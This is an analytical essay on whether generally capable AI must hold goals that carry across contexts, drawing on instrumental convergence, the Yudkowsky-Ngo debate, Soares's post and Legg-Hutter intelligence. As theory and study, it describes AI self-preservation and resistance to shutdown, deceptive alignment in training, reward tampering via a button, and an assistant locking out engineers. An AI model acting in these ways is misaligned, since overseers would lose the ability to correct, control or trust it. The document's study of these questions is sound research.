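# Whether general capability requires goals that generalize across contexts

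## The question and the terms it needs

Nearly all writers on the risks of artificial intelligence accept that a capable system can pursue a goal while it works on a task. They disagree about whether a system that plans well in unfamiliar situations must carry its goals from one situation to the next, or whether it could reason well everywhere and still pursue different goals in different situations.

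A software assistant might manage a firm's servers on Monday and plan a wedding on Tuesday. To keep the firm's website running, it asks for administrator access, buys extra storage, and works around a failed disk. For the wedding, it has to find a venue and a caterer and draw up a seating plan. It uses many of the same skills for both jobs, such as breaking a problem into steps and guessing what will go wrong. It may still have the administrator password on Tuesday, but the question is whether it still has a use for it, and more generally whether it still seeks anything it sought on Monday.

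### Capability, contexts and goals

*General capability* is the ability to do well at tasks in many domains, including domains that a system never encountered in training. The inclusion of unfamiliar domains is the most important part of this definition. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report, explains "general-purpose AI" as models that can perform a wide range of tasks rather than one function, and a model could fit that description by having practised each task separately. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, define artificial general intelligence more strictly, as AI whose domain-general skills, such as reasoning, memory and planning, let it match or outdo people at many kinds of real-world work, from writing software to running a company.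 Because such skills aren't specific to any task, one might expect them to work on a new one. General capability comes in degrees, and a system can have a good deal of it while falling short of people in many areas.

A *context* is the situation a system acts in, including its task, its instructions and the setting of its deployment. How finely to divide contexts is partly a choice. For most purposes, two disk failures three hours apart belong to the same context. A server room and a wedding are clearly different contexts, and so are a laboratory test and live use, even when the task is worded identically.

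On Monday the assistant has a *task goal*, an outcome that comes with a task and that the system drops when the task ends. A *standing goal* is an outcome that a system pursues in every context. If the firm's profits were a standing goal for the assistant, it would look for ways to increase them while booking the caterer, perhaps by steering the couple towards one of the firm's clients.

Ngo and colleagues use a related term, *broadly-scoped goals*, for goals that extend over a long time, a large scale, many kinds of task, or unprecedented situations. A goal can be broad in one of these ways without being broad in the others. Only breadth across contexts makes it a standing goal, whatever its size. Building a cathedral takes decades and a great deal of stone, but it is still a task goal if the builder drops it on completion. A standing goal can be as small as answering politely, provided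 the system pursues it everywhere.

Ngo and colleagues suggest that an advanced system might learn the broad goal of following instructions. An assistant with that goal would have it on both days, and would set the servers aside on Monday night and take up the wedding on Tuesday morning because it was following instructions. So a system that picks up and drops task goals may still have a standing goal.

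The last of the basic terms is *context-bound motivation*, a tendency to pursue an outcome in some contexts and not in others. Unlike a task goal, which is supplied from outside with the job, a context-bound motivation is already part of the system, and the context activates it. The assistant would have one if it hoarded spare storage whenever it managed servers, though nobody had asked it to, but had no interest in spare resources of any kind when it planned weddings.

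Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed an account of human values along these lines. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, describes values on their theory as influences on decision-making that become active in particular contexts. Pope and Turner call these influences "shards". For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds. The brain then reinforces the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke, so they weigh more in later decisions. On this account, the pull towards a friend's company might be strong on a free evening and absent during a tax audit. The learning does spread beyond the original occasion, since the next joke will be a different joke, but how far it spreads is an open question.

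### Subgoals that serve almost any goal

The worry about goals that carry over would be much smaller if most goals were harmless in their effects. The reason many writers think otherwise is the *convergent subgoal*, a means, such as staying switched on or gaining resources, that helps with most final goals. (A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake.)

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His main example, developed most fully in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), is a robot whose only aim is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It also has a reason to acquire computing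 power for its search and money for chess books and tutors. Its designers wrote nothing about survival or wealth into the goal. In a conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he said that it makes no difference whether the robot is built as a neural network or a theorem prover, as long as it takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal. He added that such systems would come under pressure to rank outcomes by a single utility function, a numerical score for how desirable each outcome is.

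Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some means would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses self-preservation, keeping final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. He is wary of the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People do not normally have a drive to file their tax returns, but most file them because the trouble from not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

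Bostrom imagines machines with largely unrelated final goals, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi, and making as many paperclips as possible. Energy helps with all of them, since the sand-counter has to move about and look, the calculator has to run its processors, and the paperclip maker has to bend wire. Someone who knew that a machine had one of these goals, but not which one, could still predict that it would have a use for more electricity.

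The thesis has conditions. Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to preserve itself because its final goal "extends some way into the future", and he notes that an agent without easy ways to gather or use resources may find that doing so is not worth the effort.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds two claims in Bostrom's wording. Goal Realization is the claim that certain means would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue those means. Thorstad separates them because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter to Thorstad. Pursuing some power, as everyone who hopes for a monthly salary does, is also different from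 pursuing enough to disempower humanity.

Thorstad's gap arises because one goal can restrain another. A different gap would arise if each goal motivated an agent only in its own context. The agent might then seek resources in contexts where one of its goals calls for them, but not elsewhere.

Instrumental convergence can lead an assistant with a new task goal every day to seek money repeatedly, even if it has no lasting desire for money. Most jobs go better with more money, so the assistant may press for a larger budget when it manages servers on Monday and again when it plans a wedding on Tuesday. The subgoal could arise anew from each day's task, with nothing carried over. An observer could distinguish this from a lasting desire by watching what the assistant does when the two days' tasks conflict. An assistant that has only task goals has no reason to spoil the wedding to protect what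 it gained for the servers.

### Three things that "the goal generalizes" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "the goal generalizes", which people use for quite different facts.

Generalizing across contexts can mean *persistence within a task*. For example, an assistant keeps trying to get a website running even when the disk fails, the backup is corrupt, and the supplier doesn't answer the phone.

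Generalizing across contexts can mean *transfer of skill*. The assistant learned to pursue goals when working with servers, and it is also good at pursuing different goals when working with florists and caterers.

Or it can mean *one goal in every context*, where the assistant works toward the same outcome on Monday, Tuesday, and all other days.

The differences are easier to see in a simple planning program such as PlaNet, a 2018 agent that Ngo and colleagues describe. PlaNet chooses its actions using learned models. One model estimates the current state of its surroundings. A transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), gives the probability of state sₜ given the previous state and action. A reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), predicts the reward rₜ for that state. At every step, PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, uses the transition model to predict where each would lead, adds up the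 predicted rewards for each sequence, and refines its plan accordingly.

A program built like this persists within a task by running the loop again after each surprise with the same reward model. Whether its skills transfer depends largely on how well the transition model predicts in new surroundings. For the program to have one goal in every context, the reward model would have to stay in place when the task changes and keep giving high scores to the same outcomes.

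Few systems are divided this neatly. Ngo and colleagues point out that a single neural network could also plan towards goals if it learned to represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its weights. They leave open how far existing networks do this. In a network that did, no component would be labelled as the goal.

The same paper distinguishes two ways for a system to fail in a new situation. In *capability misgeneralization* it acts incompetently, and in *goal misgeneralization* it competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. An assistant that confuses the dates and books a wedding venue for the wrong weekend shows the first kind of failure. An assistant that learned to cut costs on the servers, and now efficiently arranges the cheapest possible wedding for a couple who wanted a lavish one, shows the second. Both its skill and its cost-cutting goal have carried over.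 Better predictions would help the first assistant but could make the second worse, since, as Ngo and colleagues observe of planners with a faulty reward model, it would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

Both sides can accept that a generally capable system persists within its tasks and has skills that transfer between them. They disagree about whether a system with these two abilities must also pursue the same goal in every context. Those who think it must argue from what it takes to carry out new plans. Their opponents reply that a system can use the same general methods to pursue different goals in different contexts.

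The claim that general capability *requires* standing goals is a strong one, since a single generally capable system without them would refute it. A weaker claim is that the usual ways of training capable systems tend to produce standing goals. Ngo and colleagues offer an argument of this weaker kind. They suggest that a goal with fewer restrictions may be simpler for a network to represent, as "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English", and that training may favour what is simple. This could be right even if capable systems without standing goals are possible.

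The question also remains open if one accepts what Bostrom calls the *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom illustrates it with a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except that he never minds a pain due on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds it as much as anyone. Bostrom allows that this man could be highly intelligent, since his skill at prediction and planning might be flawless. But the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it doesn't address which ones training is likely to produce.

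### Why the answer matters

Ngo and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Even a robot with a goal as modest as fetching coffee has a reason to stay switched on. They add that this reason lasts only until the robot has fetched the coffee, whereas broadly-scoped goals lead to subgoals on much larger scales and over much longer times.

The same is true of the assistant's administrator password. If keeping the website up is only a task goal, the assistant has a reason to keep the password only until the job is done. If the firm's profits are a standing goal, it has a reason to keep the password through the wedding and the next job, and to add any other access it comes across. What it gains in one context remains useful in others, so its gains can accumulate.

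The robot and the assistant also differ in how they respond to changes in their goals. Omohundro argues that the chess robot would resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The assistant's goals change more than that between Monday and Tuesday, but because it has only task goals, it has no goal left to defend once a task is over.

Standing goals would also make good behaviour in training harder to interpret. Ngo and colleagues compare two systems that both prefer an action their trainers penalize. One plans only for the short term, so it takes that action, and training alters it until it stops. The other plans far ahead, so it has a reason to do what the trainers reward during training, to keep its goal from being altered and act on it later. They call this *deceptive alignment*, and it depends on a goal that extends beyond training.

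Task goals can still be unsafe. An assistant that locks out the firm's engineers on Monday afternoon to keep the website running has done harm, even if it would have restored their access that night. Some tasks also have no clear end. Bostrom imagines an agent whose final goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again and again, with each check raising its confidence by a little less than the one before. If it had nothing better to do and using the resources had no downside, it would never stop.

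## The argument from plans nobody has made before

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are the best-known defenders of the view that a system able to carry out new plans will also tend to have a goal. In September 2021 Yudkowsky debated the point with Richard Ngo, the first author of the deep-learning paper discussed above. Soares moderated their text chat, and Ngo and Yudkowsky published the transcript. Soares returned to the subject in a short 2023 post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. A chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the case for a general audience. *Learning to Want*, a page of the book's online supplement, says that making AIs capable of impressive enough feats "will tend to cause the AIs to want things".

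Neither author numbers the steps, but with the last one spelled out they come to roughly this:

1. Stored responses fail in new domains.
2. Success in a new domain takes a search, in which the system predicts the results of possible actions and picks actions whose results score well.
3. The search needs a target that stays fixed while the obstacles change.
4. Skill at this kind of search is not tied to any domain.
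5. So the target travels with the skill, and the system pursues the same outcome wherever it goes.

If steps 1 to 3 are right, a capable system will persist within its tasks. If step 4 is also right, its skill will carry over to other tasks. A standing goal appears only at step 5, and someone could accept steps 1 to 4 and still think the system's target changes whenever the task does.

Yudkowsky was making this claim about the first general AI that present methods are liable to produce. When Ngo summarized his view as what a capable AI "will need to be able to" do, Yudkowsky replied that very little is necessary across all designs. Soares put it more strongly in 2023. He wrote that imagining an AI succeeding at long, difficult tasks without coming to want more things means imagining "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise".

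### Why memorized responses run out

*The Road to Wanting*, another page of the book's supplement, compares two drivers. One has memorized rules for getting from one place to another, such as "sharp left at the gas station". The other has learned a street map and can plot a route between places that are new to her.

On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares retell an experiment that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1915. A digger wasp drags a cricket to the mouth of her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket. While she was inside, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. She dragged it back to the entrance and went in to check again, and Fabre reported that he could repeat this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Yudkowsky and Soares think the second wasp behaved as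 though she could learn from a failed policy, though they allow that she may only have had slightly less rigid reflexes.

In the dialogue, Yudkowsky argued against stored responses after Ngo suggested that following rules might be a natural way for a mind to work. Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. His answer was that the world is complicated, so a person who wants something simple, such as a meal, may still have to do something complicated to get it. The hunter-gatherer works out the details on the spot. A rulebook that did equally well would need a separate rule for every situation the hunter might meet, and no one could write a book that long.

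Ngo agreed with this. He had meant only that an AI could have obedience as its overall goal as easily as it could have making paperclips, and could still reason about consequences in order to obey. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who read the exchange afterwards, thought that people have a good reason to prefer rule-followers, accepting some loss of competence because rule-followers are easier to predict and trust. Neither remark refutes step 1, because even if both are right, a rulebook works no better in a domain its authors never thought of.

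Yudkowsky described the search in step 2 in deliberately abstract terms. The system looks for an action *a* that makes S(R(*a*)) large, where R(*a*) is the action's predicted result and S scores that result. It need not go through its options one by one. A cat catches mice from many starting positions, and Yudkowsky thinks it does so largely through quick responses adjusted by past successes and failures. People search more explicitly, which he thinks is part of why they have spaceships and cats do not.

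Memory and search are harder to tell apart in a language model. Ngo pointed out that GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model, could do a number of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky and Soares attributed this to a vast store of shallow patterns, which they expected to be inadequate for deep problems. But Soares admitted that he had already been surprised by how much such patterns could do. Yudkowsky was tempted to say that a model might learn to multiply 27 by 18 and still be unable to give the area of a rectangle with those sides. He then conceded that Codex, OpenAI's program-writing model, had shown that the two abilities were closely related.

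### Holding the target still

Soares's post is mostly about step 3. He considers jobs such as large, novel engineering projects, where nobody can foresee everything that will go wrong. A system that switched to pursuing something else at each setback would not finish, so one that does finish must keep returning to its target. In Soares's behaviorist sense, an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, Soares would be ready to talk about its goals.

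In his notes on the 2021 dialogue, Soares compared a working plan to a laser. The parts of a bad plan interfere with each other, such as trading five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges. The parts of a good plan all push in the same direction, and the plan includes ways to refocus the beam in fog and redirect it around mirrors. The worry is that someone trying to shut the system down would be one more obstacle to work around, like the fog. Soares added that the mathematics behind the comparison doesn't determine which way the laser points.

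An AI might not need a lasting target if it wrote out a complete plan at the start and then stopped. A reader commenting on Soares's post quoted his earlier reply to this suggestion. A complete plan for a series of biology experiments would have to cover every possible result of the first experiment, then every possible result of each experiment that might follow, so it would soon be too long to write. The instruction "Do some science and digest the actual results" is much shorter, but following it requires a reasoner who is present when the results come in.

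Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied by asking why one couldn't just ask the AI at each point which action would be best. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, sketched a way to train for this. In a project that might last six months, a person would review the AI's actions one hour at a time and rate how well they seemed to serve the long-term objective. The AI might then come to aim only at an hour's work that the rater would like. Greenblatt thought that many corporations already work this way, reaching distant goals through employees who don't share them. Another reader objected that employees do want to please their bosses, who want to please theirs. The answer was that these wants may not need to be long-term.

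I think this exchange weakens step 3 without refuting it.

A long project needs a stable goal to succeed, but the person or program that keeps asking the AI questions could hold that goal. Soares anticipates this in his notes on the dialogue, where he counts an AI and a human who replan together as a single plan with the same power to stay on course. That may describe the pair fairly, but it doesn't show that the AI itself has the goal.

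A little experimental evidence also supports a link between adapting to obstacles and finishing long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* hypothesizes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success on such tasks, and introduces simple tests for them. Scores on one adaptability test, modelled on developmental psychology, correlated at r = 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing faults in real software. The paper calls its results preliminary, and the correlation could arise only because stronger models do better at nearly everything.

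### Red cars, blue cars and chess

Yudkowsky illustrates step 4 with a system that drives red cars. It would be hard to make the system very good at this without also bringing it close to driving blue cars, because the two problems have nearly everything in common. He thinks the same is true, less obviously, of many tasks that look unrelated. People have a visual cortex but no special brain region for designing cars, and natural selection never trained them to fly into space, yet they can do both.

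Ngo's counterexample was a theorem prover, in which one AI sets mathematical problems and another learns to solve them. Ngo expected that the solver could become far better than any human without having goals about the real world. Yudkowsky replied that human mathematicians reuse faculties that once served for chipping stone axes and dealing with other people. He argued that someone who doesn't know what those faculties are will overestimate how far mathematics can be separated from other abilities.

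But he also conceded that a non-agentic superhuman prover of formal theorems would plausibly be much easier to build than a safe AI for most other difficult work. Something outside the pattern-matching part would have to direct the search, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess and Go. Science seemed to him more dangerous than mathematics, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and look for experiments that would tell them apart. Looking for such experiments is already a search for actions with particular effects.

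Ngo then asked what separates a human-level chess player from a human-level colonizer of galaxies. Yudkowsky had no simple answer, but said that part of the difference was the ability to learn new domains. Soares allows in his post that a chess program wants something, in a sense, since it steers the board towards checkmate however its opponent moves. A commenter on the post objected that the program does nothing if someone flips the board over or swaps the pieces mid-game.

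Both descriptions are accurate, because the program pursues checkmate against any move on the board and pursues nothing off it. Omohundro's imaginary chess robot would stop people from unplugging it, but only because its model of the world includes being unplugged. The real program's target stays on the board because the program has no model of anything else. Chess therefore shows that a skilled planner can have a confined target, but it gives little reason to expect one in a generally capable system, which would also model the world beyond the board.

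The car example is about ability. Yudkowsky distinguishes a system that can't drive blue cars from one that can but refuses. A driver who handles cars of both colors equally well could still take them to different places.

### Whether the target comes too

Soares relies on step 5 near the end of his post. He first argues that an AI trained to achieve one outcome may end up wanting another, though he admits this claim has even less support. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and they invented birth control. Soares then imagines an AI that has left training and taken on bigger problems, and that pursues neither the targets of its training nor those that people give it.

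Such an AI has a target that did not come with its task. The need to get past obstacles doesn't explain why it would have one. To get past obstacles, an AI has to keep a target until the job is done, but it may or may not have the same target in the next job.

The 2021 dialogue comes closest to arguing for this in its discussion of subproblems. Hard problems contain many subproblems, and Yudkowsky expects training to find one set of overlapping patterns that solves them all before it finds a separate solution for each. This is a good reason to expect shared mechanisms, and some shared direction within a single problem. Across problems, the result seems to depend on what training rewards. A single built-in target would be a simple solution if every task rewarded the same outcome, but one search that takes its target from the instructions might be simpler if each task came with its own.

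The street map in *The Road to Wanting* fits the second case fairly well. A map is better than a list of turns because it works for any destination, so a driver who has learned it can go to the bakery today and the airport tomorrow. In the notation above, general skill lies mostly in R and in the search over actions. Step 5 is about S, which could be replaced separately, like PlaNet's reward model.

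Ngo made a similar point with an imaginary planner that takes a situation and a goal and writes out a plan. If someone gave it a fictional situation, Ngo said, it would reason about consequences just as well but would not be trying to achieve anything in the real world. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system was conceivable and might be somewhat safer, but he doubted that training would reliably produce it. He also pointed out that anyone could give it the real situation instead. It would then be as dangerous as the planner Ngo was contrasting it with, even though nothing inside it had changed and it had not begun to "care" about anything.

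Yudkowsky's reply is a strong argument about danger but weak support for step 5, because the planner he describes still gets its goal from whoever is using it. The planner could do great harm on one task and have no use for what it gained when it starts the next. Much of what Yudkowsky says in the dialogue similarly locates the danger in powerful search itself. A powerful search for the wrong thing could be fatal the first time, whether or not the planner has a standing goal.

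Christiano's question about S was whether a system that is good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" would still pursue X when asked about Y instead, or would just use its knowledge of which actions lead to which consequences. He argued that in the second case people can control what the system wants by changing the prompt, and that arguments for AI risk depend heavily on people lacking that control. He accused Soares of moving between two meanings of "want". One is that the model and prompt together adapt to obstacles, which nobody disputes. The other is that the system has aims of its own that would lead it to undermine tests and safety measures.

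Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, defended Soares on this point. In his view, a prompted want is still a want, and language models already have wants when they are suitably prompted and connected to software that lets them act. He treats whether people can see and control those wants as a separate, later question. His defense seems right as a reading of Soares's title, which mentions only wanting, but it preserves the claim by giving up step 5. If a want that lasts only as long as its prompt counts, then long-horizon skill may well involve wanting, but the system may still have only task goals.

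In Soares's definition, "many starting points" could mean many versions of one task or every context the system ever meets, which makes the two easy to confuse. A system that restores a website after any kind of failure satisfies the first reading, but only a system with a standing goal satisfies the second.

Another of Soares's defenders addressed step 5 more directly, arguing that a person who answers Christiano's question has the goal of answering it only because the answer serves other goals the person already had. The defender thought an AI good enough at hard and varied questions would probably be in the same position, and that answering questions would probably not be its primary goal. A skeptic replied that being able to pursue goals is different from having one. He wrote that he could pursue arbitrary goals for arbitrary lengths of time without his whole life serving a single objective.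 Neither offered evidence about AI systems. They disagree over whether pursuing a task goal requires some underlying goal or disposition, and, if so, whether a disposition to take up whatever task comes next would be enough.

Christiano did not rule out standing goals. He thought that a system which earns high reward in a wide variety of contexts is particularly likely to want reward, or something that regularly goes with it. On this account, the goal carries over because training rewarded the same thing everywhere, and skill at long tasks plays no special role. Greenblatt's case for controllable wants assumed that people direct an agent mostly through prompts and surrounding software. He cautioned that his case would fail if most of the agent's power came from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its results. Since 2024 the leading laboratories have relied on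 reinforcement learning much more than they did when he wrote.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, later reviewed Soares's post and listed three possible ways to avoid catastrophe. First, the AI might want to achieve a distant goal but also want to act with integrity, and the desire for integrity might be strong enough to win whenever the two conflict. This leaves step 5 unchallenged and relies on one goal restraining another, the possibility that Thorstad raises. Second, the desire for the distant goal might be structured so that it doesn't make betrayal attractive in new situations. Byrnes thinks this is sound in principle but is skeptical about achieving it in practice. It directly contradicts the claim that the target must carry over unchanged to new situations. Third, people could decline to build AIs that pursue distant goals on their own, and keep humans in the loop. Byrnes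 thought that Soares had not engaged with any of these possibilities, and that nothing in the post showed catastrophe was inevitable.

### Theorems, novels and longer tasks

In 2021 a superhuman AI mathematician was hypothetical. By the end of 2026 AI systems had settled several well-known open problems. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's account that month, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, included a version of the proof in the proof-checking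 language Lean, the kind of machine-readable proof Yudkowsky had in mind.

These results support the first two steps. The models could not have memorized a solution, because nobody had one. Something must have guided the search for the counterexample. Terence Tao noted in his July 2026 post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it, although checking it is extremely quick.

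The proofs do less to decide between Ngo and Yudkowsky, who had both allowed for a superhuman prover without worldly goals. The kind of system that found them matters more, because Yudkowsky's concession was about a specialist, a shallow mind with an enormous memory for proofs, and Fable is a general-purpose model. According to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, a later version, Fable 5.2, matched or beat human professionals on 41.3% of the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. So at least one of the systems behind the new proofs is also fairly good at office work, as the example of the red and blue cars would suggest. The OpenAI proofs don't show how much else the models behind them can do, and no proof shows whether the system that found it went on pursuing anything afterward.

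Alex Turner, co-author of shard theory, tried to turn Soares's post into a more precise test. Soares had cited long books with plenty of foreshadowing as an example of what AI couldn't yet write. Turner predicted that AIs would manage such tasks without "general, cross-situational goal-directedness", and asked Soares's side for their predictions. He gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AIs could write novels that blinded raters would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from a typical American bookstore. If that happened, he was 85% confident that AIs "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it.

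Nobody seems to have scored Turner's forecast. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* reviews a sample of forecasts that came due that year, but Turner's is not among them. The nearest evidence is later and concerns short fiction. The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* quotes the writer Gwern, who thought the best entries were worth the time spent on them and might be worth rereading after careful editing. That is respectable, but it applies only to the best entries in a contest, and nobody had compared them with a random shelf of novels.

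The second half of Turner's forecast was hard to test because, as he admitted, he didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way the other side would accept. One reader replied that this was almost the whole disagreement, and that measuring it would take new science. Turner thought it would be enough to have human judges decide a bet, or to poll AI researchers on how much a given system seemed to want things. Without some such test, a prize-winning AI novel wouldn't change either side's mind.

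Task length is easier to measure. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the hours it takes a skilled human, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this the model's time horizon. Its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. This growth is faster than some well-informed people expected. In one of the 2025 forecasts that Taylor collected, Greenblatt predicted a doubling roughly every 170 days, compared with about 110 days on METR's figures.

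In 2021 Ngo imagined an AI that was good at experiments lasting hours or days but became incoherent after a week or a month, because nobody had trained it to work for that long. Yudkowsky doubted that such limits would hold, and mentioned a language model that was trained on sequences of about 380 tokens, or word fragments, and could then handle about 4,000. METR's figures show that the length of tasks AIs can complete is growing quickly. They don't show how much of the gain came from training on longer tasks, as Ngo would expect, and how much came from skill at short tasks generalizing to longer ones.

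On Soares's definition, wanting has presumably increased too. A 27-hour job has more chances to go wrong than a one-hour job, and a model that finishes it has probably had to recover from some setbacks. But this almost follows from the definition itself, and METR measures only task length. A model that dropped its target after every job could have the same 27-hour horizon as a model that pursued one outcome through all of them.

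## Definitions of intelligence that mention goals

Several well-known definitions of intelligence mention goals. The most precise is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence measure. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, it may seem to follow that a very intelligent system has goals. The definition would then guarantee that a system whose skill carries over to new domains also keeps its goal there, so the argument from novel domains would not need a separate explanation for this.

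### How the universal intelligence measure works

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, informally define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a definition they distilled from many others. To make it exact, they model an agent and an environment that take turns, with the agent sending an action and the environment sending back an observation and a reward, which is a number indicating how good the agent's situation is.

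Legg and Hutter give the agent a goal by rewarding it, which works for both dogs and machines. They had also considered building the goal in, but that would limit each agent to a single goal. Explaining the goal in words would rule out anything that can't follow an explanation, such as a dog. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, but a player who notices that the coins are biased should change strategy.

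The score of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, described only by how likely it is to take each action after each possible history.
- μ is an environment. It gives the probability of each observation and reward, given what has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
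- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for more.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

In Legg and Hutter's definition, the environment μ supplies the reward to the agent π, so a tester can set a different goal by changing only the environment. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, gets a very low score because it can do nothing in any environment other than chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

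### Left moves and right moves

Suppose there are only two environments, each with a weight of one half. Both last 100 rounds, and in each round the agent moves left or right. One environment gives a reward of 0.01 for every left move, and the other gives the same reward for every right move. The learner in the table below tries left first and switches to right if it gets no reward.

| Agent | Left pays | Right pays | Score |
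|---|---|---|---|
| Always moves left | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| Moves at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Learns from the reward | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

The agent that always prefers left scores no better than one that tosses a coin. Its score would be the same even if it understood that the second environment rewards moving right and still preferred left. On this measure, a strong preference lowers an agent's score wherever the environment rewards something else, so an agent must serve many goals to score highly.

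A high score is evidence of flexibility only if the weights cover a good variety of goals, as Legg and Hutter intended. The weights depend on K(μ), which varies with the programming language used for the shortest program, or strictly with the choice of a reference computer. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the reference computer alters program lengths by at most a constant, which they expect to be small for reasonable choices. But a difference of only ten bits changes a weight about a thousandfold. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that the right choice of reference computer can make any agent optimal. For example, a perverse choice could give nearly all the weight to the environment that rewards left moves, and the agent that always moves left would then score close to 1. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*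 (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects simplicity as the basis for the weights.

### Whether AIXI's goal comes from the definition

AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had described earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in and weighs each one by its simplicity and how well it fits the history so far. It then works through all possible futures and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, partly because no program can compute K.

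AIXI supports the opposite reading of the measure. It moves left in one environment and right in the other, but its standing goal in both is reward. It would also have convergent subgoals, since an AIXI that expected to lose reward by being switched off would have a reason to prevent it. Legg and Hutter partly agree, writing that the agent's goal is "in a sense" fixed, like a dog's goal of getting treats, but flexible in a broader sense because the treats may depend on any trick the trainer chooses. If the best possible agent has this goal, one might expect other agents to come closer to having it as their scores rise.

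One way to test this is to look for an agent that scores well without the goal. The learner in the table could be one. It might treat the first payment as a clue about which job it has, then move left only because that is the job. Legg and Hutter put no limits on what happens inside an agent, so this learner gets the same score as one that cares only about reward.

They would behave differently in a third environment, where moving left gives a reward of 0.005 a round but pressing a button wired directly to the reward signal gives 0.01. The learner that uses reward as a clue keeps moving left and gets half the available reward. A reward-seeker that explores finds the button and gets nearly all of it. Because E contains environments like this, the first learner can't reach the top score, but it can still reach a high one if such environments have little weight. An agent can therefore score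 well without the goal of maximizing reward, although AIXI and agents that closely imitate it do have that goal.

Existing systems give another reason to distinguish the two. Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, *Reframing Superintelligence*, points out that reward shapes an agent's behavior during reinforcement learning, but the trained agent then uses its skills without receiving any. The agent might still have learned to want reward, as Christiano suspects of some systems, but that would be a result of its training.

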